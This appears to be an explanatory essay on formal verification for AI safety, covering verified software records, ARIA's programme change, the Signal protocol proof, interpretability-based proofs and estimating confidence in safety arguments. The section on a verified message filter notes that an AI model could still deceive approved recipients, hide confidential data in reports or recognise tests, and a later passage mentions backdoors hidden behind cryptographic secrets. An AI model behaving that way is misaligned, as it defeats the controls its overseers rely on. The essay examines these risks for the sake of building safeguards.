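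Finally, he doubted that the world could avoid the problem by using AI only to build verified tools. He expects machine learning to keep outperforming explicit software at the tasks it does best, so some developers will keep using it. Developers can also easily turn a tool into an agent by repeatedly asking it for the best next action and carrying out the answer. Tegmark and Omohundro expect no loss of performance, because they think the strength of neural networks is in learning, not in running what they have learned. To deal with people who ignore the rules, they would require processors worldwide to run only proven code. That would take an international agreement, which a proof can't bring about. This objection stands, since Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge that technical solutions are insufficient unless the world adopts them.

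### The record of verified software

Ordinary software provides evidence of how proved components perform in use. Its specifications are far simpler than any that involve harm to people, so AI developers should probably expect worse results.

The best-known example is seL4, a microkernel, the small core of an operating system that keeps other programs apart. Gerwin Klein and colleagues reported in 2009 that they had proved its 8,700 lines of C code correct. The proof ran to about 200,000 lines and took about 20 person-years, including work on reusable tools. They assumed that the compiler, the hardware and 600 lines of assembly code worked correctly. In 2013, Klein and two colleagues extended the proof to the compiled program, so users no longer had to trust the compiler for that part of the code. Proof engineers can thus remove assumptions one at a time, but each one takes a separate project.

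The effort seems to have been worthwhile. The US defence research agency DARPA had professional attackers try to break into vehicles that used verified components. Ammann reports in the 2026 programme thesis *Safeguarded AI* that seL4 and other components withstood sustained attack on real systems, including a helicopter that can carry a crew. The hardware assumption still matters, however. Dalrymple and colleagues note that attackers have broken some formally verified systems by exploiting physical weaknesses in the hardware. For example, a program that reads one row of a memory chip often enough can sometimes change the contents of a neighbouring row, even if the code is supposed to prevent this.

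CompCert, a C compiler, comes with a proof that the programs it produces behave as their source code requires. Xuejun Yang and colleagues at the University of Utah tested it and other compilers on randomly generated programs and published the results in 2011. They reported more than 325 previously unknown bugs to compiler developers. In CompCert, they found six cases of wrong output from a part the proof did not cover, and its main developer responded by extending the proof. They also found that CompCert's description of one processor left out a limit on the size of a number, so the compiler could produce an instruction that the processor did not have. About six processor-years of testing revealed no wrong output from the proved parts.

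*An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) reports 16 bugs in IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar, three verified systems that coordinate several computers. Some of the bugs crashed servers, returned wrong results or invalidated the proofs' guarantees. All 16 were in the specifications, the verification tools, or the unverified code that connects a proved program to the operating system. The researchers spent more than eight months looking for mistakes in the proved protocols and found none.

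Such a bug can arise if a proof assumes that each message arrives either whole or not at all, but the connecting code cuts off any message longer than a fixed limit. The proved program then receives input that its proof doesn't cover. A specification can also state the wrong guarantee. MIT's *Study of correctness of verified systems*, a set of lecture notes on the research, gives the example of whether a system guarantees that it will carry out each request at most once.

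These three cases are good evidence that proof works inside its boundary, and they show a safety assessor where to look for the remaining errors. For a microkernel or a compiler, the boundary is a few interfaces that engineers designed and documented. A general-purpose AI system has a much larger boundary, which includes whatever people do with its answers.

### ARIA changes course

The largest attempt to put guaranteed safe AI into practice has moved towards conventional software. The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) launched its £59 million Safeguarded AI programme in 2024 under David Dalrymple, lead author of the guaranteed safe AI proposal. ARIA planned to develop the mathematical tools, train specialised AI systems to use them, and demonstrate the result in physical systems such as energy grids and supply chains. It hoped this would build a consensus that powerful AI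 should be deployed only through gatekeepers.

In November 2025, ARIA cancelled the next stage of the specialised AI work shortly before applications closed. In ARIA's interview *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explained that general-purpose models had improved faster than he had expected and would probably acquire most of the necessary skills anyway. He had already thought it more likely than not that no team would be selected. ARIA moved the £18 million set aside for this work into a broader, open-source toolkit for mathematical proof.

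ARIA later dropped its planned second round of demonstrations in physical systems and made cybersecurity the priority. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page explains that the original plan assumed developers might not make high-risk AI openly available, and rapid progress proved this wrong. Ammann, who replaced Dalrymple as director, adds that an international consensus on gatekeepers is now less likely to arrive in time. The programme now aims to make society more resilient to powerful AI that is already in circulation. Existing projects on physical systems continue, including one on pharmaceutical supply chains, and physical systems remain a longer-term goal.

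Dalrymple's leading candidate for a first demonstration was a formally verified firewall for power grids, water systems and air traffic control. Equipment in these systems increasingly communicates over the internet instead of dedicated wires. In 2026, ARIA also invited proposals from teams that would build and verify security-critical components, and from other teams that would attack them.

ARIA did not cite failed attempts to build world models as a reason for the change, so the change does not show that guaranteed safe AI is impossible. But the programme will now put less effort into testing the most doubtful part of the idea. In the area it chose, the world model consists mostly of what a computer can do and what an attacker can send to it. DARPA's earlier results also influenced the choice, and Kathleen Fisher, who led that research, is now ARIA's chief executive.

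The toolkit's success depends on whether AI can reduce the work that proofs require. Tegmark (2025), in a later talk also called *Provably Safe AI*, reports that AI systems asked to write code together with a proof succeeded in 82% of cases in the verification language Dafny, 44% in Rust and 27% in Lean. His group is applying the method to the messaging app Signal. Ammann expects that as proofs become easier to produce, trust will concentrate in the specifications and assumptions, which people will still have to understand and audit.

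### What can now be proved

The most realistic targets are small programs that control what an AI system can reach. Dalrymple and colleagues list several that need little or no model of the outside world: computers that nobody can log in to without the right credentials, DNA machines that cannot make certain pathogens, and AI processors that work only in a given place or for a limited time. Security specialists also see a need for this work. In *AI Security Priorities*, Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) asked more than 20 leaders and experts what would do most to improve AI security, and formal verification of security properties ranked ninth by importance. The paper's example is a mechanism that provably prevents an AI from exfiltrating data without authorisation. One author co-founded a company that sells tools for overseeing AI agents, which the paper discloses as a conflict of interest.

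Suppose a company runs a language model that can send messages, and routes all of them through a small program. The property is

for every message m, if the program sends m, then the destination of m is on the approved list.

This holds for every message the model could write, so the proof can ignore the model's billions of parameters. It holds even if the model recognises tests or an attacker controls its inputs. The company also has to show that the hardware works as assumed and that the model has no other route to the network, which a verified kernel such as seL4 can help to establish. Fonseca and colleagues' results suggest that the connecting code needs especially thorough testing.

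The proof limits where messages can go, but not their effects. The model could still deceive an approved recipient, or hide confidential data in an ordinary-looking report. The company could prove that the system follows stricter rules, such as a maximum message length or a fixed set of permitted replies, but these would make the model less useful. The company has to rely on testing, monitoring and human judgement for the effects of the messages that remain possible.

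## Deciding whether to accept a proof that nobody understands

An engineer can read a proof about a small message filter from beginning to end, but a verifier's proof about a neural network may consist of hundreds of thousands of cases. Even after a computer has checked them all, people may be unable to explain why the property holds, except by saying that no case violated it.

Suppose a verifier has proved a property of an AI system and an independent checker has accepted the certificate. No one can explain the result briefly enough for a person to follow, and no experiment can confirm it, because the failures it rules out would be too rare or too dangerous to observe. A judge then has to decide whether the result is enough to justify putting the system into service.

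### Mathematicians met the problem first

In 1976, Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved that four colours are enough to colour any flat map so that neighbouring regions differ. They compiled a list of nearly 2,000 arrangements of regions, and the smallest map that needed a fifth colour would have to contain at least one of them. A computer spent over 1,000 hours showing that such a map could contain none of them, because in each case one could shrink the arrangement, colour the smaller map with four colours, and extend the colouring to the original map.

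The philosopher Thomas Tymoczko objected in *The Four-Color Problem and Its Philosophical Significance* (1979) that a proof must be surveyable, meaning that a mathematician can go through it and see that each step follows. Nobody could survey the computer's part of the four-color proof, so belief in the theorem depended on evidence that computers work, much as belief in a physical theory depends on evidence that the instruments work. Tymoczko compared the computer to Simon, an imaginary Martian genius whose colleagues trust him so much that they accept "Simon says" as a proof.

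The computer's part of Appel and Haken's proof of the four color theorem has held up well. In 1981, Ulrich Schmidt found a significant error in the part they had done by hand, and they later repaired it. Georges Gonthier completed a fully machine-checked proof of the theorem in 2005.

Thomas Hales's proof of the Kepler conjecture shows how hard it can be for people to check such an argument in full. The conjecture states that no arrangement of equal-sized balls fills more than about 74% of space, the density of a grocer's stack of oranges. The proof Hales announced in 1998 had about 300 pages of text and three gigabytes of programs and data. After several years, twelve referees reported that they were 99% certain it was correct but could not check everything. Hales then led a team that rewrote the proof in a form software could check, finishing in 2014.

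The Boolean Pythagorean triples problem has never had a readable proof. The task is to colour each whole number red or blue so that no three numbers with a² + b² = c² all have the same colour. Marijn Heule, Oliver Kullmann and Victor Marek reported in 2016 that this is possible for the numbers up to 7,824 but not for those up to 7,825, and nobody has a simple explanation for why it fails there. Their solver ruled out all of the roughly 10²³⁵⁵ ways to colour 7,825 numbers in about two days on 800 processor cores. It produced a 200-terabyte proof, which a separate program checked.

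A much more important theorem may now be in the same position. According to Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results*, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic announced on 20 November that, with help from the AI model Claude, he had proved the Riemann hypothesis, a problem connected with the distribution of prime numbers. He provided about 17 million lines of code in Lean, a language for machine-checked proofs. The organisation that develops Lean ran its checker and said the next day that it had "full confidence" in the proof.

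Mathematicians can judge for themselves whether code like this proves the right statement, because the hypothesis and the definitions behind it are short compared with the proof. In each of these examples, the theorem is also exactly what people wanted to know. A safety property is often a substitute for what people want, so the examples give more reason to trust proof checkers than to trust the properties engineers choose to check.

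### The case for relying on the checker

Mathematicians already accept proofs that probably no single person has checked in full. The proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a central result in algebra, takes up more than 10,000 pages by about 100 authors. Mathematicians announced in the early 1980s that it was complete, but it had a gap that Michael Aschbacher and Stephen Smith closed only in 2004, with about 1,200 more pages.

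Tyler Burge argues in *Computer Proof, Apriori Knowledge, and Other Minds* (1998) that relying on a computer need not turn mathematics into an experimental science. A mathematician on page 50 of a proof trusts her memory of page 10 without first proving that her memory works, and she also trusts colleagues. Burge holds that people are entitled to accept what an apparently rational source presents as true unless they have reason to doubt it, and he extends this to computers. The programs used to verify AI systems are known to have bugs, which is a reason for doubt, so a judge needs more than this default trust.

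Juan Durán and Nico Formanek offer a more demanding standard in *Grounds for Trust* (2018). Under their view, called computational reliabilism, a person is justified in believing a computer's result if the process behind it usually gives correct results, even if nobody can follow that process. They wrote about scientific simulations and named four sources of evidence for reliability: checks of the program and its model, agreement between different models, a history of successes and failures, and expert knowledge.

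A good proof checker does better on these measures than most simulations. The part of its code that has to be right is small enough for experts to read in full. Hindustan Times points out that programmers have written versions of Lean's core checker in several languages, so one version can check another. The versions could still share a mistake, but a false proof would have to exploit that mistake to pass them all.

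Alex John London applies similar reasoning to medicine in *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* (2019). Doctors used aspirin for about 70 years before anyone discovered how it works, and they still do not fully understand how lithium treats bipolar disorder. London argues that regulators should care more about whether a medical AI system is accurate in its intended use than about whether anyone can explain it.

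Acting on a convincing explanation can even do harm. In the 1980s, doctors gave heart-attack survivors drugs that suppress irregular heartbeats, because these often precede sudden death. The drugs did suppress the irregular heartbeats, but a trial reported in 1989 found that patients on two of the drugs died more than twice as often as patients on a placebo.

However, both medical lessons depend on trials, which the judge here does not have. A certificate can replace a trial as evidence that a formula is true, and it covers every case rather than a sample. But a trial can measure whether patients survive, which is what they care about. If the formula for a safety property is a poor substitute for safety, even a perfectly reliable checker will not reveal that.

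### The case for demanding an explanation

Richard De Millo, Richard Lipton and Alan Perlis argued in *Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs* (1979) that mathematicians trust a theorem because colleagues read its proof, explain it to each other, simplify it and use it in their own work, which tends to expose mistakes. Nobody does this with proofs about programs, which are long, dull and seldom useful for anything else. De Millo and colleagues imagined a programmer who gives a verifier a 300-line program, returns hours later to find a 20,000-line proof and the message "VERIFIED", and learns very little from the result.

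Proof certificates partly answer this objection, since a small checker will go through the 20,000 lines more thoroughly than any colleague. But a checker only detects gaps in the proof. Readers also ask whether the theorem is the right one, notice that it depends on an odd assumption, or find that the same idea solves another problem.

In *Program Verification: The Very Idea* (1988), James Fetzer argued that a proof can establish what follows from a description of a program, but cannot guarantee how a physical machine will behave when it runs the program. He did not think social processes were the main issue, and his objection applies equally to proofs that everyone understands. It still supports the case for explanation slightly, because someone who knows why a property holds can tell engineers which parts of the machine to test most thoroughly.

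AI has made the dispute more urgent. Gavran (2026), in *The Case Against Formal Verification, 50 Years Later*, observes that people don't fully understand the programs AI agents write, which increases the need for proof, and that the same agents make proofs easier to produce. Engineers could therefore end up with programs and accompanying proofs that nobody understands.

### What an explanation could add

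If a certificate already shows that the property holds, an explanation has to help in some other way to be worth its cost.

Trying to understand a proof could reveal that the property is wrong. *The Prover Is the Judge* (2026) describes security software that AI agents wrote together with its proofs, in which some defects survived. An encoder for cryptography designed to resist quantum computers was correct for only one set of parameters. Another component derived keys with parts swapped, yet passed every check the prover required. Anyone who tried to explain why the encoder worked for all parameters would probably have found the error.

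Reading the specification is a more direct way to find such mistakes than explaining the proof, which takes a lot of work. Tolmach and Klaus (2026) write in *The proof is in the spec* that as proofs become easier to produce, the difficulty becomes choosing specifications, models and assumptions. Their employer sells verification services, but the defects that remained in the security software support their claim.

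An explanation could also let a judge predict what happens outside the proved range. For example, a computer can quickly check that n² + n + 41 is prime for every n from 0 to 39, which is a complete proof for that range. Those 40 results don't show that the formula fails at n = 40, where it gives 1,681, or 41 × 41. Writing the formula as n(n + 1) + 41 makes the failure predictable, because both terms are multiples of 41 when n = 40. A judge who has only the 40 results should insist that the system reject every other n.

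Finally, an explanation could remain useful after the system changes. A network's certificate no longer applies after retraining, but if the reason for the property still holds, an engineer may be able to reuse most of the argument. This matters less when a new proof is quick to compute. Jia and Rinard, for example, could repeat their check of every rounded input to a collision-avoidance network after each round of training, because it takes less than a second.

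AI is making proofs about ordinary software cheaper too. *Scaling Verification of Cryptographic Software with Aeneas, Rust, and Lean* (2026) estimates the cost at a few dollars per line of the program. The project's agents produced about 125,000 lines of proof for 5,100 theorems. Their proofs were wordier than human ones, but only 14 were longer than 500 lines, so people could still read most of them one at a time.

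### Using an explanation to shorten a proof

*Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) measures what understanding contributes to a proof. Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to work out, from a network's weights, what algorithm the network has learned. The researchers trained 151 small transformers, each with one layer and one attention head, to read k numbers between 0 and 63 and output the largest. They aimed to prove a lower bound on accuracy, the share of all possible sequences for which the network gives the right answer.

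When k = 4, there are 64⁴ sequences, or about 16.8 million. A brute-force proof runs the network on every one and counts the correct answers. This gives the network's exact accuracy but doesn't explain how the network achieves it.

The shorter proofs use what the researchers found inside the networks. The attention head gives more weight to larger numbers, then copies the number with the most weight to the output. A proof can therefore group the sequences by three numbers: the largest, the last in the sequence, and another that might draw attention away from the largest. Checking only the worst case in each group reduces the work from 64⁴ sequences to about 64³ groups. A still shorter proof replaces the table of attention weights with a simple pattern based on the size of each number, and adds a limit on the errors this causes.

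The table gives the approximate amount of work each proof takes, ignoring constant factors. The network represents each input internally as a list of d = 32 numbers, and there are v = 64 possible inputs.

| Proof | Growth in work | Steps when k = 4 | Average accuracy proved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brute force | vᵏ⁺¹ × k × d | 137 billion | 99.9% |
| Groups of sequences | v³ × k² | 4.2 million | over 95% |
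| Groups and a simplified attention pattern | v² × (k² + d) | 200,000 | a little over 80% |

Gross and colleagues tried 102 proof strategies. Shorter proofs generally required more understanding of the network, and a more accurate understanding gave better bounds. The same strategies worked on networks trained from different random starting points, which supports the idea that an explanation can hold for more than one set of weights.

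For someone judging safety, the brute-force proof is clearly best when k = 4, because it is feasible to run and a bound of 80% on a network that is right 99.9% of the time would be useless for approval. Brute force becomes infeasible by k = 10, when it would have to check about 10¹⁸ sequences, while the proof by groups needs only about 26 million steps.

Gross and colleagues identify small, unstructured errors as the main obstacle. When a simple pattern replaces a table of weights, it leaves a small remainder at each entry. Suppose that 100 remainders, each between −0.01 and 0.01, affect an output. They will usually largely cancel, but a proof has to allow for all 100 having the same sign, which gives a total error of up to 1. These allowances grow from one part of the network to the next, and the bound soon becomes too weak to use.

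Proofs can also expose gaps in an explanation. Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a Unified and Verified Understanding of Group-Operation Networks*, studied small networks that had learned to combine rearrangements of five objects. They could not derive a useful accuracy bound from previously published explanations. Their own explanation let them prove at least 95% accuracy for 45% of the networks, in about a third of the time brute force needed. An explanation that sounds right to experts may therefore leave much of a network's behaviour unexplained.

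### Explanations without a proof

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit research organisation, is pursuing what it calls heuristic explanations, which do not have to be proofs. *Formalizing the Presumption of Independence* (Christiano, Neyman and Xu, 2022) proposes treating quantities as unrelated unless someone has pointed out a connection. If the 100 remainders are unrelated, their total will usually be about 0.1 or less instead of the worst-case 1. This estimate is not guaranteed, and a newly discovered connection can change it.

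*Formal Verification, Heuristic Explanations and Surprise Accounting* (Hilton, 2024) describes surprise accounting, a method for telling good heuristic explanations from bad ones. This method adds the surprise contained in the explanation to the surprise that remains once one accepts the explanation. An event with probability p has a surprise of −log₂ p bits, so one result of a fair coin toss has a surprise of 1 bit.

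For example, suppose a circuit reads 10 bits and outputs 1 for all 1,024 possible inputs. If each output were as random as a coin toss, this result would be a surprise of 1,024 bits. An engineer notices that the last gate outputs 1 whenever at least one of its two input wires carries a 1, and that the second wire always carries the opposite of the first. If the second wire could have come from any of 16 places in the circuit, its position is a surprise of 4 bits. Nothing else about the output is surprising, so the total falls from 1,024 bits to 4. Listing all 1,024 outputs would prove the same property, but the list takes 1,024 bits, so by this measure an exhaustive proof explains nothing.

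Nobody knows whether every striking regularity has such an explanation. *A Computational No-Coincidence Principle* (Neyman, 2025) turns this question into a precise conjecture about reversible circuits, which scramble 3n bits without losing information. There are 2²ⁿ inputs that end in n zeros, and each has a chance of about 2⁻ⁿ of producing an output that also ends in n zeros. A random circuit should therefore have about 2ⁿ such cases, or 1,024 when n = 10. A circuit with none would be an extraordinary coincidence. The conjecture is that every circuit with none has a short explanation that a fast program can recognise, and that this program rejects all supposed explanations for at least 99% of random circuits. Such an explanation is weaker than a proof because the program may wrongly accept one for up to 1% of random circuits.

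ARC's practical goal is to estimate the probability of outputs too rare to find by sampling. A judge would want to know this probability for a catastrophic failure. *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) compares methods for estimating it in small transformers, using next tokens with probabilities between one in 100,000 and one in a billion. Each method could run the model about 65,000 times. Wu and Hilton used about four billion runs to establish the true probabilities.

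Importance sampling picks inputs that make the rare output more likely, then corrects for that bias. Activation extrapolation fits a probability distribution to the model's internal values and calculates how often they would produce the output. Both did better than ordinary sampling, and importance sampling did best. Wu and Hilton still see a reason to pursue activation extrapolation, because importance sampling has to find inputs that cause the failure, which may be impossible if someone has hidden a backdoor behind a cryptographic secret.

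In 2026, ARC reported better results for networks with random weights. *Estimating the Expected Output of Wide Random MLPs More Efficiently than Sampling* describes a method that calculates the approximate distribution of values in each layer without running the network on any input. If the network is wide enough, the method matches the accuracy of sampling with less computation, and it does particularly well on rare events. Trained networks are harder because training creates the kind of connections between weights that an explanation has to account for.

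ARC's *AlgZoo* (2026), a collection of trained networks with between 8 and 1,408 parameters, gives an idea of how much harder it is to understand a network than to prove something about it. ARC's researchers believe they more or less fully understand a network with 32 parameters, but they put substantial effort into one with 432 and did not succeed. Katz and colleagues proved properties of networks with about 13,000 weights in 2017. Anyone who refused every proof without a full explanation would therefore have to reject nearly all neural networks, including many that verifiers handle well. Heuristic estimates could not yet replace those proofs, because nobody can say how far wrong they might be for a trained network.

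### The proof about Signal's encryption

One recent unread proof concerns ordinary software. On 10 November 2026, Google DeepMind announced that AI agents had proved security properties of the Signal protocol, which encrypts messages in Signal, WhatsApp and Google Messages. *AlphaProof Code* (Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo et al., 2026) describes how the system worked.

1. People and an AI agent wrote specifications in Lean that state what the code must guarantee.
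2. The team added a formal description of AArch64, the instruction set of the processors in most phones.
3. Other agents searched for proofs that the compiled code meets the specifications.
4. Lean's core checker accepted a proof only if it matched the approved specification.

The proofs cover the handshake in which two people agree on a secret key, and the Triple Ratchet, which keeps replacing their keys as they exchange messages. They show that the handshake stays secret and that each person is talking to the right partner. They also prove forward secrecy, which protects old messages if someone steals the current keys, and post-compromise security, which protects later messages once the thief has lost access.

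The agents wrote about 6.5 million lines of Lean, or 130,000 pages at 50 lines a page. (The summary of DeepMind's announcement, Kohli and Chaudhuri's *Formal Verification of Signal’s Protocol with Gemini* (2026), gives over three million lines, which is also far more than a team could read.) People still have to trust the specifications and processor description that the proofs depend on, which are about 26,000 lines, or about 520 pages.

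According to ETV Bharat's *AlphaProof Code* (2026), human experts reviewed every specification, and AI agents flagged about 1% of the codebase for people to re-examine. Tom's Hardware's *Google DeepMind AI engineers conjure mathematical proof of Signal's encryption protocol* quotes the researchers' main lesson, that "once proofs become cheap, the hard question is what to prove," and reports that most of the team's effort went into specifications, not proofs.

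Tom's Hardware also calls the proof "complete", which overstates it. EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Uses AlphaProof Code to Verify a Compiled Signal Harness* (2026) explains that the agents verified a small command-line program, linked to Signal's library, that sets up one-to-one conversations and exchanges messages. The proof leaves out key generation, so it would still be valid if a phone generated keys that an attacker could guess. Libnanews' *Signal* adds that the proof assumes the low-level cryptographic components meet their specifications.

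The kind of attacker a proof assumes also matters. EconoTimes reports that the proofs about message exchange assume an attacker without a quantum computer. A separate proof covers a future quantum attacker, but it is symbolic and applies only to the secrecy of the handshake. Symbolic proofs assume that nobody can break the encryption without the key, and check whether an attacker could get round it by intercepting, replaying or recombining messages.

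The researchers tested their specifications by restoring two bugs that Signal had already fixed. For each, the agents produced a checked proof that the faulty program violated a security theorem. This is good evidence that the specifications are not empty, although two bugs are a small sample. The researchers found no new vulnerabilities in the code they covered, according to Infobae's *Google DeepMind usó IA para verificar matemáticamente la seguridad del cifrado* (2026).

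The project took four weeks, whereas the proof of the much smaller seL4 microkernel took about 20 person-years. Infobae reports that the researchers had a head start from Signal's own verification of smaller parts of the code, and that Google would not disclose the cost. Chaudhuri said the team does not want AI to generate both the goals and the proofs without human control.

Signal is a favourable case for accepting an unread proof, because cryptographers can explain why the protocol should be secure. Most of the proof, about 5.3 million lines by Tom's Hardware's count, connects the processor instructions to that well-understood design. A reader would probably learn little from them. A neural network has no such design, so an unread proof about one leaves much more unexplained.

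### When an unexplained proof is enough

A judge can accept a proof that nobody understands if people can assess everything the checker takes as given. People must be able to read the whole specification and the list of assumptions, and people who did not write them should have reviewed them. The proof must apply to the system as deployed, and a safeguard must keep the system within the range the proof covers. After any change, the system needs a new proof before it returns to service.

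The rounded version of the collision-avoidance networks can meet these conditions. The property can be stated in a few lines, the rounding layer maps every measurement to a case the program has checked, and a new check takes less than a second. An explanation of the weights would hardly change the decision. The decision would still apply only to single advisories, because the proof does not cover the flight that follows.

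For Signal, the proof is enough to support the claim that the tested code protects one-to-one messages under the listed assumptions. It doesn't show that a user's messages are private, because that also depends on the phone, the rest of the app and how the app generates keys. Understanding more of the 6.5 million lines would not change this. If someone breaks the verified program's encryption, engineers will know to look for the cause in the assumptions, the specifications or the checker.

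An unexplained proof is not enough when the proved property is only a proxy for the harm and nobody knows how closely the two match. For example, suppose a company proves a limit on the harm scores that a second model gives its chatbot's replies. The company still needs to know what makes that model give a low score, and whether a harmful reply could get one. An unexplained proof is also not enough if the system will meet situations outside the proved range and has no safe way to refuse them. In both cases, an explanation can supply some of the evidence that the proof does not, but only after someone has tested the explanation's predictions, because experts have believed convincing explanations that turned out to be incomplete or wrong.

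## Estimating how much confidence a proof earns

A system that has been proved never to fail still has some probability of failing, because the proof may contain a mistake or depend on a false assumption. Someone who accepts the proof still has to estimate that probability.

### The chance that the argument is flawed

Suppose a safety report puts the probability of a disaster at one in a billion. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that this is only the probability if the report's argument is sound. Since an argument is either sound or flawed, the laws of probability give

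P(failure) = P(failure | sound) × P(sound) + P(failure | flawed) × P(flawed),

where the vertical bar means "given that the argument is". For a verified system, the argument includes the proof, the property, the world model and the claim that the product matches the file the verifier read.

Suppose an engineer calculates that a system fails once in a billion uses if the argument is sound. She thinks there is one chance in 1,000 that the argument has a flaw, and that a system with a flawed argument would fail once in 100 uses. Then

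P(failure) = 10⁻⁹ × 0.999 + 10⁻² × 10⁻³ ≈ 10⁻⁵.

This total is 10,000 times the calculated figure, and nearly all of it comes from the possible flaw. If the engineer proves that failure is impossible, the 10⁻⁹ becomes 0, but the total is still about 10⁻⁵.

The probability of failure given a flaw in the proof is the probability of failure the engineer would assign without the proof, so tests can help estimate it. By the 3/n rule, 300 failure-free trials support an estimate of about 10⁻². With 30,000 failure-free trials, the estimate falls to 10⁻⁴ and the total probability of failure to 10⁻⁷. Showing 10⁻⁷ by testing alone would take 30 million trials. Combining the proof with tests this way works only if the flaw does not also make the tests unreliable.

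A proof also gives more assurance over a system's whole working life than one would expect from the figure of 10⁻⁵. A system that fails at random once in 100,000 uses on average will almost certainly fail within a million uses. But a flaw in an argument is there from the start or not at all. If the engineer's argument is sound, the chance of a failure in a million uses is about 0.1%. If it is flawed, failure is nearly certain, but the chance of a flaw is also only 0.1%. The total chance of a failure in a million uses is therefore about 0.2%.

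### How often arguments fail

Ord and colleagues looked for evidence on how often published arguments are wrong. In a large database of biomedical papers, journals had retracted about 6 in 100,000. A statistical model estimated that the rate would be between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 if every journal received as much scrutiny as the leading ones. Many flawed papers are never retracted, so the true rate of serious flaws is probably higher. In a sample of papers from *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal*, about 11% of the statistical results contained errors, mostly from rounding or copying.

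These rates don't transfer directly to a proof that a computer has checked. Ord and colleagues divide an argument into a theory, a model that applies the theory to the case, and a calculation within the model:

P(sound) = P(theory adequate) × P(model adequate | theory adequate) × P(calculation correct).

A proof certificate mainly improves the last factor. If the factors are 0.9999, 0.99 and 0.999, the chance of a flaw is 1.1%. Making the calculation perfect reduces this only to 1.0%, because most of the doubt is about the model. The bugs that Fonseca and colleagues found in verified distributed systems fit this pattern, since none was in the proved protocols.

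Experts can get the model wrong even when they know the theory and the stakes are high. In 1954, American physicists expected the Castle Bravo nuclear test to yield 4 to 8 megatons, but it yielded 15. They had left out the reactions of one form of lithium, and those reactions supplied most of the energy. Fallout reached inhabited islands and a Japanese fishing boat, and one of the boat's crew died.

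### A flaw in a collider's safety argument

Before the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider opened, some people feared that it might create "strange matter" that would convert the whole Earth into strange matter too. Physicists replied that cosmic rays have caused similar collisions for billions of years without destroying the stars. An influential analysis put the risk below 2 × 10⁻⁹ per year. Ord and colleagues counted about 30 steps in its reasoning. If each step had a 1-in-10,000 chance of error, the chance of at least one error would be about 0.3%, more than a million times that bound.

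The argument did contain a flaw. In 2005, after the collider had run for five years, Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom noticed that the Earth's survival is weaker evidence than it seems. Even if such disasters were common, anyone asking the question would live on a planet that had escaped them. Tegmark and Bostrom corrected for this and still found a risk below 10⁻¹² per year. So a flawed argument can have a true conclusion, but nobody could rely on that before the correction.

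The safety analysis for a later machine, the Large Hadron Collider, used three arguments in sequence. The first was that any black hole the collider made would evaporate at once. If it didn't, it could be dangerous only if it quickly lost its electric charge, which is unlikely under current physics. If both arguments failed, the observed lifespans of dense stars would still rule out black holes that could consume the Earth quickly. If each argument had an independent 1% chance of failing, the chance of all three failing would be one in a million. The arguments share some of the same physics, so the real chance is probably higher.

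Ord and colleagues thought even this did not settle the matter. They supposed that society would accept a risk equivalent to 1,000 expected deaths and that the safety argument had a 1-in-10,000 chance of being flawed. With 6.5 billion lives at stake, the chance of disaster if the argument was flawed would have to be below 0.15%, and nobody had made a case for that figure. Michelangelo Mangano, one of the physicists behind the black-hole analysis, spoke in a talk of probabilities below 10⁻⁴⁰ (*Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research*, 2017), but no human argument is reliable enough to support a number that small.

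### Two arguments for one claim

A second argument reduces the chance of relying on a flawed one, provided the two don't fail for the same reason. Littlewood and Wright (2007), in *The Use of Multi-legged Arguments to Increase Confidence in Safety Claims*, calculated how much it helps. They considered the claim that a system fails less than once in 1,000 demands, supported by two "legs". One was a run of tests without a failure, and the other was verifying the system against its specification.

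The testing leg depends on an oracle, the means of deciding whether each test result is right. Littlewood and Wright pessimistically assumed that a wrong oracle would accept every test result and that any system would pass verification against a wrong specification.

In a favourable example, each leg alone left a 12% doubt about the claim, and the two together left 4.5%. Multiplying the two doubts, as if they were independent, would have given 1.4%. Even the 4.5% depends on a generous assumption, that the specification and the oracle have a 10% chance of both being wrong, when independence would give 17.5%. (The paper's text describes the association between these errors as positive, but its probabilities make it negative.) If that chance were instead 25%, as far above 17.5% as 10% is below it, the same formula would leave a doubt of about 9%.

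Joint errors seem likely in practice because an engineer who misunderstands the system's purpose may get both the specification and the oracle wrong. In one of Littlewood and Wright's examples, adding 19,921 failure-free tests to a successful verification raised confidence only from 67.018% to 67.025%.

A successful verification can even reduce confidence. In another example, 10,006 clean tests alone gave 99.96% confidence in the claim, but adding a successful verification lowered it to 96.7%. The imagined expert was almost sure that the specification was right but thought the system had less than a 1% chance of being perfect. Out of 100,000 such systems, about 34 would have a wrong specification, and all 34 would pass verification. Of the other 99,966, only about 850 would pass. A pass therefore raises the chance of a wrong specification from 0.03% to nearly 4%. The expert also believed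 that a wrong specification usually comes with a wrong oracle, which would make the clean tests worthless.

Littlewood and Wright doubt that real experts would hold some of these beliefs, and they leave open how often the problem arises in practice. Still, a surprisingly easy proof is a reason to reread the specification. A project can also make its two legs more independent by having different people derive the specification and the test oracle, each from the original need rather than from the other.

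### A simple verified channel

Some systems have two channels, either of which can bring the system to a safe state. The channels may fail on the same difficult demands, as Knight and Leveson's program versions did, so assessors cannot simply multiply their failure rates.

*Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems* (Littlewood and Rushby, 2012) identifies a case where multiplying probabilities is legitimate. Channel A is complex and will sometimes fail. Channel B is simple enough that it may be perfect, meaning it will never have a critical failure however long it runs. Let pA be the probability that A fails on a randomly chosen demand, and pB the probability that B is not perfect.

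1. The system fails only if both channels fail.
2. B can fail only if it is imperfect, so the probability of a system failure is at most the probability that A fails and B is imperfect.
3. B is perfect or imperfect before any demand arrives. If we already know pA and pB, seeing A fail on one demand tells us nothing more about B.

Therefore

P(system fails on a demand) ≤ pA × pB.

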